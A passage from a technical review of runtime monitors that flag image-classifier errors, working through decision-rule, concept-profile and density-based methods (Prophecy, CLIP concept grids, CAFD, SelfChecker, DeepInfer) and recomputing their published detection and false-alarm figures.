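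neuron 1 on AND neuron 2 off ⇒ correct

The remaining path, with both neurons on, contains one correct prediction, (1, 0), and one wrong one, (4, 3), so it is impure and yields no rule.

The 2025 tool can also compare activations with thresholds. Neuron 2 outputs 1 for (1, 0) and 7 for (4, 3), so a threshold of 4 separates them, and a single rule now covers all three correct predictions:

neuron 1 > 0.5 AND neuron 2 ≤ 4 ⇒ correct

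A rule's support is the number of training examples that satisfy it, which is 2 for the on/off rule and 3 for the threshold rule. A rule with a support of 1 may reflect a quirk of one image rather than a pattern that many examples share. A rule's recall on the training data is its support divided by the number of training examples with the same label, which is 2/3 for the on/off rule and 3/3 for the threshold rule.

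Every rule has 100% precision on the training data because Prophecy discards any path with lower precision. That precision is therefore no evidence that a rule will work on new inputs.

### A rule for misclassified digits

*Prophecy* includes a real rule for the errors of a small MNIST classifier. It applies to a layer of 32 neurons. Writing n₄ for the activation of neuron 4, and so on, the rule is:

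n₁ ≤ −1.73 AND n₂ ≤ 5.02 AND n₄ > 0.7 AND n₅ > −3.6 AND n₇ ≤ 3.86 ⇒ wrong

The path in the tree tests neurons 1 and 7 twice, but only the stricter threshold for each matters. The other 27 neurons can have any value, so the rule describes a box that is open on most sides.

The rule has a support of 54 and covers about half of the misclassified training images. On separate validation images, its precision fell from 100% to 80% and its recall from 50% to 30%. These round figures could come from as few as 12 errors among 15 flagged images, so they are rough estimates. Still, the drop in both suggests the rule partly describes peculiarities of the training images.

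A rule for correctly classified fives generalised much better than the error rule. It covered 81% of them in training and 78% in validation, where its precision was still 100%. Its support was 4,332, about 80 times that of the error rule. However, correct fives were easier to identify because the rule applies to the output layer. It requires the score for "five" to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit on the scores of the other nine digits, which is close to requiring that the network choose "five" by a good margin.

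As with boxes, the profile of wrong predictions suffers most from a lack of examples. Pinconschi and colleagues had this problem with an image classifier that made few errors on its training data, and balancing correct and wrong predictions before building the trees helped.

### Voting across layers

A monitor usually has one tree for each of several layers. Each test in a tree has a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, so an input can follow only one path, and each tree contributes one vote, "correct" or "incorrect". The monitor returns the majority verdict, or "uncertain" if there is a tie.

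Suppose a classifier has two dense layers, in which every neuron takes input from all neurons of the previous layer. Each is followed by a ReLU activation layer. With a tree for each of the four layers, three images might get these votes:

| Image | Dense 1 | Activation 1 | Dense 2 | Activation 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | incorrect | correct | Correct |
| B | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect | Uncertain |
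| C | incorrect | incorrect | correct | incorrect | Incorrect |

The operator has to decide what to do with image B. Pinconschi and colleagues count "uncertain" as "incorrect" when they score the monitor, so "uncertain" verdicts add to both the detections and the false alarms.

All votes have equal weight, regardless of the rules' support. If image B had satisfied two "correct" rules with a support of 2,000 and two "incorrect" rules with a support of 3, the result would still be a tie. The votes are also not independent, because an activation layer contains the same values as the dense layer before it, except that negative ones become 0. The trees for these two layers will therefore often make the same mistakes.

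Unlike a box monitor, a tree cannot flag an input as unfamiliar. Suppose a new input to the five-example network gives 1,000 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2. It satisfies the threshold rule for correct predictions, although neuron 1 never exceeded 2 in the training data. A box around the three correct predictions would exclude it. Pinconschi and colleagues therefore say that monitors built from a network's training profile apply mainly to inputs that resemble the training data.

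### Following the tree instead of searching the rules

The original implementation stored the rules in a dictionary and compared each new input with them one after another. This is slow because a large tree has many paths, and rules with a shared beginning repeat the same tests. The collision-avoidance network for drones that Gopinath and colleagues analysed has 50 neurons in each hidden layer, and a single one of those layers produced 6,084 rules. (These rules predict the network's choice among five steering commands, but rules for correct and wrong predictions have the same form.)

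The new version keeps the tree itself. An input follows one branch at a time from the first test, so the monitor never evaluates conditions on other branches. In an on/off tree for 50 neurons, this takes at most 50 tests, because no path needs to test the same neuron twice, while searching the list may mean trying thousands of rules.

*Prophecy* reports an average saving of 69.59% in inference time for image classifiers. The number of tests probably falls by much more, but the classifier still has to compute the activations, which takes the same time with either method. Pinconschi and colleagues had already queried the trees directly in their 2024 study.

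Keeping the tree also means that inputs on impure paths get a verdict, which is the more common label among the training examples in the final group. A search through the rules finds no match for these inputs because Prophecy has discarded those paths.

### What a solver can prove

A rule summarises a finite number of examples. For some rules, a solver can prove that the network gives the same class to every possible input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested. Gopinath and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex, and the 2025 tool uses one called Marabou. For a rule about the digit 5, the tool works as follows:

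1. It selects the rule for "five" with the highest support.
2. It finds the smallest and largest value of each pixel, and of each neuron in the layer, among the training images that satisfy the rule. These ranges define the region.
3. For each of the other nine digits, the solver searches the region for an input to which the network gives a higher score for that digit than for "five".
4. If the solver shows that no such input exists for any of the nine, the network classifies everything in the region as a five.

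If the proof fails or takes too long, the tool shrinks the region, first by fixing the layer's values to those of a single training image and then by fixing the pixels as well. The last attempt always succeeds, but it covers only one image, which a developer could check by running the network once.

*Prophecy* reports that the proof for the fives described above took 15 seconds. For a rule about the digit 2, the solver ruled out six of the other nine digits but timed out on the remaining three, after 20 minutes in total.

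If the proof succeeds, no attacker can change the network's answer by altering an image, provided the altered image stays inside the region. The region is usually smaller than the set of inputs that satisfy the rule, because the rule leaves many neurons unrestricted and the proof holds only within the ranges from step 2. A monitor that relies on the guarantee must therefore check those ranges as well as the rule.

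The proof cannot establish that the network's answer is correct, because the solver has the network's weights, which determine the prediction f(x), but not the true class Ω(x).

*Prophecy* faces this difficulty with a network that estimates the noise from an aerofoil. One of its rules covers estimates with an error below 0.192. To prove the rule, the solver would need the true noise level for every input in the region, which is unknown. The tool therefore tests the weaker property that all estimates stay within 0.192 of the range of estimates for the training examples that satisfy the rule. If those estimates ran from 1 to 3, an estimate of 1 would pass even if the true value were 3.

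A network can even make the same error throughout a region. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their network had classified as a 2, and computed a box of inputs that follow the same on/off pattern. The network misclassified many other images drawn from this box in the same way. They suggest retraining the network on such images. A monitor can therefore rely on a proven region only if its inputs belong to the class that the network gives them.

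Developers need labelled data to check whether a rule separates correct from wrong predictions. For networks too large for a solver, Gopinath and colleagues propose accepting a rule if its conclusion holds with at least a chosen probability τ among the inputs that satisfy its conditions. When the conclusion is "the prediction is correct", this probability is the rule's precision, which a developer can estimate on held-out data. The developer still needs this estimate even if a solver has proved the rule.

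### Rules for a large vision-language model

*Prophecy* also describes an experiment that used CLIP as the classifier. CLIP is the large image-and-caption model that Hu and colleagues considered too heavy to use as a monitor. It had to tell cars from trucks by choosing the caption most similar to each image, and it was right on 98.12% of 5,173 images. The developers used its 97 errors and 400 of its correct predictions to build and test rules.

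They recorded the activations in the 18th layer of CLIP's image encoder. The encoder represents an image as 257 pieces with 1,024 numbers each, which makes 263,168 activations per image. Extracting the rules took only 81 seconds. The published table shows one rule for wrong predictions and one for correct predictions:

| Rule for | Support | Training precision | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
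|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 21 | 100% | 43.75% | 36.36% | 8.16% |
| Correct predictions | 277 | 100% | 92.33% | 66.99% | 69.00% |

*Prophecy* concludes that the rules "show potential", but the test figures do not support this. The percentages imply that the training set had 300 correct and 48 wrong predictions, and the test set 100 and 49. From these totals one can work out how many test images satisfied each rule:

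- 11 images satisfied the rule for wrong predictions, of which 4 were errors.
- 103 images satisfied the rule for correct predictions, of which 69 were correct and 34 were errors.

About 67% of test predictions were correct, so a precision of 66.99% is no better than accepting images at random. The rule for correct predictions accepted 69% of both the correct predictions and the errors. The rule for wrong predictions was barely better, with a detection rate of 8% and a false-alarm rate of 7%.

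Its precision would be far below 36% in use, because errors made up a third of the test set but only 1.9% of CLIP's predictions on the original images. At that error rate, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 2%.

These are two rules from a larger tree, and the full monitor might do somewhat better. But the gap between training and test results is typical of overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training examples. The tree could use any of 263,168 neurons to separate 348 images. By comparison, the two layers used for the digit rules had 32 and 10 neurons, and 60,000 training images were available.

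Such accidents can easily occur even if no neuron has any connection with CLIP's errors. For a given neuron, the chance that its six highest values all came from the 48 wrong predictions would then be about 1 in 190,000. But there are 263,168 neurons, and the six lowest values would do just as well, so we would expect two or three such cases by luck alone. In each case, a single threshold would pick out six errors with no false alarms. A rule with several thresholds can isolate many more, because the tree can choose from all the neurons again at each test. Activations in a real network are correlated, which reduces the number of independent chances, but there are probably still far too many for 48 errors to rule out luck.

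In an appendix, *Prophecy* describes an attempt to improve the rules by dividing the examples into four groups, according to vehicle type (car or truck) and whether the classification was correct. The new rules for errors recognised 1 of the 21 misclassified cars in the test set and 3 of the 28 misclassified trucks. The earlier rules also found four errors, but raised 11 alarms instead of 12. The new rules for correct predictions reached a precision of 59% for both cars and trucks, but this measure is stricter than the earlier one because the vehicle type also has to match.

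The division left the tree with even fewer examples of each kind of error, 20 cars and 28 trucks. All four published rules also test neuron 396, with the two car groups on one side of the threshold and the two truck groups on the other. So the tree used one of its tests to separate cars from trucks, which CLIP already did with 98% accuracy.

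## Concept profiles built with a vision-language model

Hu and colleagues build profiles of a classifier's behaviour from named properties that people choose, such as "metallic" and "ears". Boxes and decision rules describe that behaviour using neuron values, and a developer cannot learn anything about the image from a condition such as n₄ > 0.7. CLIP, a large image-and-caption model, turns each named property into a vector. Comparing the classifier's embedding with these vectors shows which properties are strongest in the embedding. The monitor then compares this result with those from earlier correct and wrong predictions.

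### Carrying an embedding into CLIP's space

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and in the version used here each produces a vector of 512 numbers. Its developers trained the two together, so that an image and its caption give vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how well two directions agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

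To get a vector for "metallic", the developer gives the text encoder several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and averages the resulting vectors, so nobody has to label images as metallic or not. This procedure comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024).

The classifier in the case study is ResNet18. Its embedding also has 512 numbers, but they do not correspond to CLIP's. Moayeri and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a linear map can connect the embeddings of two such models. Hu and colleagues use a map of this kind:

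m(z) = Mz + d

Here z is the ResNet18 embedding, M is a 512 × 512 matrix and d is a vector of 512 constants. They chose M and d on 21,000 training images to make m(z) as close as possible, on average, to CLIP's embedding of the same image. On test images, the map accounted for 78.6% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings.

In one example from Mangal and colleagues, ResNet18 classified a photo of a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the photo correctly, but it also produced "ship" when given the mapped ResNet18 embedding. The map may have been inaccurate for this photo. But if ResNet18's encoder had already given the plane an embedding typical of ships, an accurate map would preserve that error.

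### A grid of comparisons

Hu and colleagues tested the method on RIVAL10, part of the ImageNet photo collection with ten classes of animals and vehicles. They used the 18 properties that people had annotated in the photos: wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall, wings, wet, ears, coloured eyes, hairy, long snout, floppy ears, tail, mane, horns, beak and patterned.

For each image, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the mapped embedding and each of the 18 concept vectors. It then records, for every pair of concepts A and B, whether A is stronger than B. The result is a grid of 0s and 1s, which Hu and colleagues call a semantic heatmap. Suppose an image of a truck has a similarity of 0.26 to "wheels", 0.24 to "metallic" and 0.17 to "ears". With only these three concepts, the grid would be:

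| Is the row stronger than the column? | wheels | metallic | ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheels | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| metallic | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ears | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full grid has 18 × 18 = 324 cells, but a ranking of the 18 concepts determines all of them. The 18 cells on the diagonal compare a concept with itself, so they are always 0. The other 306 form 153 opposite pairs, because "wheels > ears" and "ears > wheels" cannot both be true. These 153 comparisons also constrain each other. If wheels is above metallic and metallic is above ears, then wheels must be above ears.

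A ranking doesn't include the size of the differences. "Wheels > ears" is 1 whether the two similarities differ by 0.09 or by 0.0001, much as an on/off pattern is the same for weak and strong activations.

To build the profiles for "truck", the developer takes labelled images that the classifier classified as trucks and separates those that show real trucks from those that show other objects. Averaging the grids of each group gives the share of images for which each comparison holds. If "metallic > ears" holds for 90 of 100 correctly classified trucks, its cell in the correct profile is 0.9. The developer then replaces every share of at least 0.6 with 1 and every lower share with 0.

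Hu and colleagues chose 0.6 because it gave the highest detection accuracy in their experiments with adversarial inputs. They do not mention using a separate set of images to choose it, so the reported accuracy may be somewhat too high.

### Intersection over union

The monitor measures the similarity between an input's grid and a profile by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of cells that are 1 in both divided by the number that are 1 in at least one. It flags the input if the grid's IoU is higher with the profile of incorrect behaviour than with the profile of correct behaviour.

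For a small example, number the cells and list only those that are 1:

- the input has cells {1, 2, 3, 5};
- the correct profile has cells {1, 2, 3, 4};
- the incorrect profile has cells {2, 5, 6}.

The input and the correct profile share three cells, and five cells appear in at least one of them, so the IoU is 3/5 = 0.6. The input and the incorrect profile share two cells out of five, which gives 0.4. The monitor accepts the prediction.

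IoU also depends on how many cells a profile keeps, which can distort the comparison. Barring ties, every input has exactly 153 cells equal to 1, one from each opposite pair. If a profile keeps K cells and the input matches m of them, then

IoU = m / (153 + K − m)

Even a perfect match (m = K) scores only K/153, so a profile with few cells cannot score highly. This puts inconsistent profiles at a disadvantage because they keep fewer cells. When a comparison holds for between 40% and 60% of a group's images, neither it nor its opposite reaches the 0.6 threshold, so the profile keeps neither cell.

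Incorrect profiles are likely to be inconsistent, because the objects that a classifier mistakes for trucks may include ships, cars and planes. Suppose the correct profile keeps 140 cells and the incorrect one keeps 80. An input with 153 cells that matches all 80 cells of the incorrect profile has an IoU of 80/153, or 0.52, with that profile. If it also matches 105 of the 140 cells in the correct profile, its IoU with that profile is 105/188, or 0.56. The monitor therefore accepts the prediction, although the input matches the incorrect profile completely and violates a quarter of the correct one.

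A profile built from very few images can have the opposite problem and keep cells that arise by chance. With a single image, every comparison holds for either 0% or 100% of the group, so the profile keeps all 153 cells. With 12 images, a comparison that is equally likely to go either way has a 39% chance of leaving a cell in the profile. With several hundred images, that almost never happens.

### What has to run in deployment

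Hu and colleagues want to avoid running CLIP on every new image, so they use its text encoder only once, to produce the 18 concept vectors, and its image encoder only to fit the linear map. At run time, the monitor applies the map to the embedding that ResNet18 already computes, ranks the concepts and compares the resulting grid with two stored profiles.

Even the map need not be a separate step. Let q be a concept vector scaled to length 1. Its similarity to the mapped embedding is q · (Mz + d), divided by the length of Mz + d. That length is the same for all 18 concepts, so it does not affect their ranking. What remains can be rearranged:

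q · (Mz + d) = (Mᵀq) · z + q · d

The developer can compute Mᵀq and q · d in advance. Each concept then requires 512 multiplications per image, or 9,216 for all 18. This is less than twice as many as ResNet18's head requires for its ten class scores.

Mangal and colleagues used the same cancellation to express "A is stronger than B" as a linear inequality on the ResNet18 embedding. They could then search whole regions of embeddings for counterexamples to statements such as "whenever the network predicts truck, metallic is stronger than ears". Each search took at most a few seconds with a standard solver.

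Using only ResNet18's embedding of the image keeps computation low, but the monitor cannot recover any information that the encoder has lost. The monitor analyses the embedding along directions supplied by CLIP, but it does not run CLIP on the new image.

### Results for ordinary misclassifications

Hu and colleagues built the profiles from three quarters of ResNet18's correct predictions on the test images and three quarters of its 163 errors, and tested the monitor on the rest. The table shows their results converted to detection and false-alarm rates.

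| Class | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 80% | 39.0% |
| Car | 50% | 15.4% |
| Plane | 100% | 7.9% |
| Ship | 50% | 57.3% |
| Cat | 100% | 6.2% |
| Dog | 75% | 13.3% |
| Equine | 50% | 92.3% |
| Deer | 66.7% | 14.5% |
| Frog | 66.7% | 28.2% |
| Bird | 100% | 3.9% |
| "Total" | 16.3% | 4.9% |

The test set contained only about 41 errors, or about four per class, so a single image can change a class's detection rate by about 25 percentage points. The 80% detection rate for trucks may mean that the monitor detected four errors out of five. The false-alarm rates are more reliable because each class had about 120 correct predictions. For trucks, a rate of 39% means about 46 false alarms.

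For ships and equines, the monitor flagged a larger share of correct predictions than of errors. The comparison is uncertain because there were so few errors, but the monitor rejected 92% of correctly classified equines, which is too many for it to be useful whatever its detection rate. A correct profile with too few cells could cause these rejections, but Hu and colleagues do not report how many cells each profile kept.

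The "Total" row cannot be a weighted average of the rows above it. Its detection rate is 16.3%, but the lowest rate for any class is 50%. Its false-alarm rate of 4.9% is also too low. Only birds have a lower rate, so birds would have to account for more than half of the correct predictions, but each class accounts for only about a tenth.

The two sets of figures correspond to very different monitors. The estimates below use the 41 errors and about 1,209 correct predictions in the test set. The second row gives each class equal weight.

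| Source of the rates | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision | Error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Total" row | 7 | 59 | 11% | 2.9% |
| Average of the ten classes | 30 | 336 | 8% | 1.2% |

Without a monitor, the error rate is 3.3%. The monitor makes little difference if the total is right. If the class rows are right, it removes most of the errors but also rejects more than a quarter of the correct predictions.

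The scarcity of errors, which Hu and colleagues give as the reason for the low total, does not explain why the total is lower than the figure for every class, because the class figures come from the same scarce data. The total may come from a single pair of profiles for all ten classes, though Hu and colleagues do not describe such a test. For the adversarial inputs, the totals do agree with the class averages. The preprint they posted in March 2025 has had only one version, so no later version corrects the total.

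They claim in their introduction a detection accuracy of "approx. 80%" for both misclassifications and adversarial inputs. The total row does not support this for misclassifications. In that row, 16.3% of misclassifications were detected, and averaging that with the share of correct predictions accepted gives 56%. The same average over the class rows is 73%, which is closer. For adversarial inputs, the average is 78% without the attack that rarely fooled the classifier.

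### Errors in the encoder and errors in the head

Hu and colleagues also used CLIP to locate the source of ResNet18's errors, which helps to explain which ones a concept profile could catch. CLIP correctly classified 145 of the 163 images that ResNet18 misclassified. For each of these 145, they then used CLIP to classify the mapped ResNet18 embedding into one of the ten classes. If CLIP still chose the right class, the encoder had probably represented the image well and the error came from the head. Otherwise, they attributed the error to the encoder. This gave 84 head errors and 61 encoder errors.

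The monitor should detect head errors more easily than encoder errors. If the encoder represents a truck well but the head classifies it as a ship, the strongest concepts in the embedding will still be those of a truck, and the grid will differ from that of a typical ship. After an encoder error, the embedding may resemble those of real ships, in which case the grid will too.

For trucks, Hu and colleagues compared the average grids of the 474 correctly classified images with those of eight encoder errors and 14 head errors. The average difference per cell was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. They expected encoder errors to differ more because the grids describe the encoder's output. But part of the gap may be due to chance, since an average over eight images varies more than an average over 14.

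The comparisons that changed most in the encoder errors involved wheels and text, with differences of 0.25 to 0.45. Hu and colleagues suggest that the encoder has trouble with these features and that developers could retrain it on suitable images. This possible weakness needs further investigation, because there are only eight images and each one shifts a cell by 0.125.

The division into encoder and head errors also suggests a simpler monitor. It would use CLIP's text vectors to classify the mapped embedding, and flag the image if that class differed from ResNet18's prediction. By definition, this would catch all 84 head errors, or at least 52% of the 163 failures. It would need no profile of incorrect behaviour and, like the original monitor, would run only the linear map and a few similarity calculations.

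Another experiment by Hu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the false alarms. To check their method, they put random weights into the head and left the encoder unchanged. The damaged network misclassified 4,672 images that CLIP classified correctly. For 4,571 of these (97.8%), the mapped embedding still gave the right class. The simpler monitor would therefore probably disagree with only about 2% of ResNet18's correct predictions, and around half of its alarms would be real errors. That is much better than either reading of the results above, but Hu and colleagues did not test such a monitor.

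### Adversarial inputs

Hu and colleagues had plenty of adversarial examples because they could create an altered version of every test image. They built the incorrect profile for each class from altered images that ResNet18 assigned to that class, and again kept a quarter for testing.

The experiments used three attack methods. FGSM changes the image in a single step, PGD takes many small steps, and FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. An l∞ attack limits how much each pixel can change, while an l2 attack limits the total change to the image. The last row of the table is for a random mixture of the attacks.

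| Attack | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, l∞ | 74.0% | 5.7% |
| FAB, l∞ | 68.3% | 5.0% |
| PGD, l∞ | 67.8% | 20.8% |
| PGD, l2 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Mixture | 63.1% | 15.3% |

The monitor flagged 9.7% of the images altered by the l2 attack, but ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of the altered images correctly. At most about 46 of the roughly 1,250 altered test images were therefore failures, and accepting the others was correct. The table includes every flagged image, whether or not it fooled the classifier, so it does not show how many of the 46 the monitor caught.

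The l2 attack was weak because Hu and colleagues set the same numerical limit, 8/255, for every attack. In an l∞ attack, that limit applies to the change in each pixel value, while in an l2 attack it applies to the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so if the change is spread evenly, each value can change by only about a fiftieth of one brightness level. The 96.3% is therefore poor evidence that ResNet18 can resist l2 attacks in general.

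Attacks that fool the classifier mostly affect the encoder. Hu and colleagues attributed 93.27% of the errors caused by the l∞ version of PGD to the encoder. When such an attack makes ResNet18 classify an image as a truck, the concepts typical of trucks become strong, as they would for a real truck. The other concepts follow a less regular pattern, since the altered images originally showed birds, frogs and other objects. The monitor relies on these differences, which may explain why it works better on these attacks than on ordinary errors. It also had far more examples to learn from, with hundreds of altered images per class instead of about 12 ordinary errors.

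The concept grids also show which comparisons an attack leaves unchanged. For images of trucks, "rectangular > horns" and "long > ears" held about as often after the l∞ attack as before it, while "wheels > tail" and "metallic > long snout" did not. Most comparisons between a typical truck concept and an untypical one were similarly unstable.

In practice, the monitor would probably do worse than the table suggests. Hu and colleagues built the profiles from the same attacks they used in the test, so the results do not show how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar one. An attacker who knows the monitor could also look for a change that fools both the classifier and the concept ranking, which would not be hard to attempt because the concept scores are simple functions of the embedding. Half of the test images were altered, and if only one in a hundred were, the FGSM rates would give a precision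 of about 12%.

### What CLIP's concept scores measure

A grid of named concepts shows the developer what the classifier has detected in an image only if a high score for "wheels" means that the image contains wheels.

Mangal and colleagues checked whether the scores rank relevant concepts above irrelevant ones. They called a concept relevant to a class if people had marked it in more than 70% of the class's training images. For trucks, this gave six relevant concepts and 12 irrelevant ones, making 72 pairs in which the relevant concept should score higher. On test images of trucks, most of these comparisons usually held, both for CLIP's own embeddings and for mapped ResNet18 embeddings. The exceptions mainly involved the concept "text". These results show that the scores suit the class, but not that they depend on the visible parts of the object.

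Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's score for a part depends on the part being visible. They compared images of the same class with and without the part visible, and added images of another class that never has it. On ImageNet, the average score for the part was 19.35 when it was visible, 19.18 when it was not, and 14.82 for the other class. In 40% of the comparisons within a class, the group without the part visible scored higher. On a bird dataset, this happened in 50% of comparisons, the rate expected by chance.

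Editing the images gives a similar result. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), researchers replaced the pixels that showed certain concepts, such as the sea and the freight in pictures of ships. The models still assigned 96% of the edited images to their original class. The embeddings also still contained the removed concepts, apparently because the encoders had inferred them from the rest of the picture.

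This can help a monitor. A truck photographed from an angle that hides its wheels will probably still score high for "wheels", so the hidden wheels alone need not cause a false alarm. But if the scores mostly reflect the class, the 18 concepts indirectly measure which class the embedding resembles, and CLIP can measure that directly, as in the simpler monitor above. The concept names are also less useful for explaining an alarm, because a low score for "wheels" does not show that the classifier overlooked them.

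Hu and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They tested one classifier on one dataset and relied on people to choose the concepts. The method works only for images that CLIP handles well, and their version of CLIP was 14.8% accurate after changes in brightness. A monitor for outdoor cameras would have to handle such changes every day. Hu and colleagues also say that the classifier's embedding should have about as many dimensions as CLIP's for the map to work well.

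### Concepts for a thousand classes

The grids grow with the square of the number of concepts. The case study needed two profiles of 324 cells for each of ten classes, or 6,480 cells. With 1,000 classes and 1,000 concepts, it would need two billion. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) criticises the method for this reason and replaces the grid with one number per concept.

This number is the concept failure ratio:

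ratio(concept) = misclassified training images with the concept / all training images with the concept

If CLIP finds "snow" in 200 training images and the classifier misclassifies 30 of them, the ratio for "snow" is 0.15. The candidate concepts come from Visual Genome, a large database of described images, so nobody has to write a list for each task. For a new image, the system uses a linear map like the one in the case study to map the classifier's embedding into CLIP's space, then finds the ten closest concepts and looks up their ratios.

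The ratio combines correct and wrong predictions in a single profile, but it ignores the predicted class, so it only shows how difficult a concept is in general. An image with snow gets the same value for that concept whether the classifier labels it a polar bear or a toaster. Hu and colleagues' grids could in principle flag the toaster prediction as unusual, because each class has its own profiles.

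Abbasishahkoo and colleagues feed the concept ratios into a logistic regression, a simple model that estimates a probability from a weighted sum. Its other inputs include the class probabilities and a measure of how many similar training images belong to the predicted class. The concept ratios and the measure of similar images had the largest weights. These weights show that the model uses the concepts, but they don't measure how much worse it would perform without them.

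The system is also meant for a different task, ranking unlabelled images so that testers can label the ones most likely to reveal distinct faults. A fault here is a cluster of similar failures. On ImageNet, the 500 highest-ranked images out of 50,000 revealed about 405 distinct faults. The top 500 revealed about 380 when ranked by DeepGini, a score computed only from the class probabilities, and about 370 when ranked by softmax confidence. Ranking all 50,000 images took 840 seconds, compared with 105 for softmax confidence.

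The system built by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found 25 more faults than DeepGini, an increase of 7%. They describe the gain as 21%, which is the share of DeepGini's gap to a perfect score that the system closed.

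## Three monitors rerun on the same benchmarks

Most developers test their monitors on classifiers and data of their own choosing, which makes the results hard to compare. In 2024, Pinconschi and colleagues ran Prophecy, which uses decision rules, and two other monitors, SelfChecker and DeepInfer, on the same classifiers. Two of the four researchers, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, had helped to develop Prophecy. The researchers ranked DeepInfer first on average. But detections and false alarms appear to be swapped in their tables for DeepInfer and Prophecy, and correcting this leaves DeepInfer close to chance on most of the data.

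### SelfChecker

Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, started from an observation by Kaya and colleagues that a network can reach the right class in an inner layer and then change to a wrong one in the final layer. SelfChecker therefore infers a class from each layer and compares these classes with the final prediction:

1. The developer runs the training images through the network and groups the activations by layer and true class.
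2. For each group, SelfChecker estimates a density, which is high where the training activations are common and low where they are rare.
3. For a new input, SelfChecker finds the class with the highest density in each layer.
4. It raises an alarm if at least half of a selected set of layers point to a class other than the predicted one.

The density comes from kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve K on each of the m training values x₁, …, x_m and averages the curves:

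f(x) = (1/(m·h)) · Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

The bandwidth h sets the width of the curves. Suppose a layer had a single neuron, with training values of 1, 2 and 3 for trucks and 5 and 6 for ships. With h = 1, a new input that gives the neuron a value of 3.5 has a density of 0.17 for trucks and 0.07 for ships, so this layer points to "truck". If the network predicts "ship", the layer counts towards an alarm.

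Not every layer is useful, so for each predicted class, SelfChecker tries every combination of layers on validation data and keeps the one that detects errors with the highest F1 score. A network with eight layers has 255 combinations, and one with 20 layers has more than a million. On a 16-layer network for clothing images, SelfChecker detected 50.7% of errors with the selected layers, at a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, and 33.4% with all the layers, at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

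A second vote then checks the first and can cancel an alarm or raise a new one. It uses layers and weights that reflect how often the network confused each pair of classes on the validation data. For a 20-layer clothing classifier, the second vote reduced false alarms from 323 to 91 and detected errors only from 402 to 376.

SelfChecker groups the training images by true class, so an image of a truck that the network mistook for a ship still contributes to the truck density. It has no separate profile of incorrect behaviour. It uses wrong predictions only from the validation data, to choose the layers and set the weights of the second vote.

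Xiao and colleagues report an average detection rate of 60.6% and a false-alarm rate of 2.0% across ten pairings of a network with an image dataset. Dissector, which trains extra classifiers on the network's inner layers, detected about as many errors (60.1%), but its false-alarm rate averaged 7.7%.

SelfChecker also suggests a replacement class with each alarm, but these suggestions are evidently much less reliable than the alarms. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, they raised the accuracy of an eight-layer network from 80.45% to 80.63%, a net gain of 18 images in 10,000. The suggestions must have replaced correct answers with wrong ones in about 164 false alarms, so they corrected about 182 of the roughly 1,210 errors detected, or 15%.

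### DeepInfer

In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) derive conditions on the input from the network's weights. They adapt Dijkstra's "weakest precondition" method, which works backwards from a program's desired result to the inputs that guarantee it.

DeepInfer starts with the condition that the network's output is at least 0.95. It works backwards through the layers to find a lower limit for each input feature, such as a patient's age. It then counts how often the validation inputs violate each limit, and uses the average count per feature as a threshold. For a new input, it compares each feature's violations with the threshold. The verdict is "incorrect" if more features are above the threshold than below it, "correct" if fewer are above, and "uncertain" if there is a tie.

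The published algorithm leaves the scale of this threshold unclear. The inputs in a validation set can together violate one limit hundreds of times, but a single new input can violate it only once.

Separate limits for each feature also do not guarantee the desired output. For example, suppose a network outputs sigmoid(x − y), where the sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The output is at least 0.95 when x − y is at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Of the many pairs of x and y that meet this condition, DeepInfer's inversion rule picks the least-squares solution, x = 1.47 and y = −1.47, and turns it into the limits x ≥ 1.47 and y ≥ −1.47. The input (2, 2) satisfies both limits but produces an output of only 0.5, while (4, −2) violates the second limit and produces 0.998.

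The starting condition, an output of at least 0.95, is also questionable. The tests used yes-or-no classifiers, typically with a single output, for which such a high value means a confident "yes". A confident "no" has an output near 0, so it fails the condition even when it is correct. DeepInfer therefore seems to identify inputs that produce a high output, which the classifier does not necessarily get right.

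DeepInfer computes its threshold from validation inputs without regard to whether the classifier was right on them, so it has no profile of correct or incorrect behaviour.

### DeepInfer's original results

Ahmed and colleagues report a recall of 0.98 for DeepInfer on accurate models, compared with 0.59 for SelfChecker. But DeepInfer's figure is the share of correct predictions that it accepts, whereas SelfChecker was designed to be scored on the errors it flags. One credit-risk classifier made two errors, and both monitors missed them. DeepInfer also raised five false alarms and SelfChecker none, yet the table lists a recall of 0.97 for DeepInfer and 0 for SelfChecker.

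Another headline result is a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong predictions. The calculation appears to use the totals for 29 classifiers, 12 of them for a bank dataset much larger than the other three. These 12 have far more violations and recorded errors than the rest because the bank dataset has more inputs. Whether a classifier belongs to the bank dataset is alone correlated at about 0.90 with its number of violations. The 0.88 correlation is therefore weak evidence that violations identify the errors of any one classifier.

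### Benchmarks and repairs

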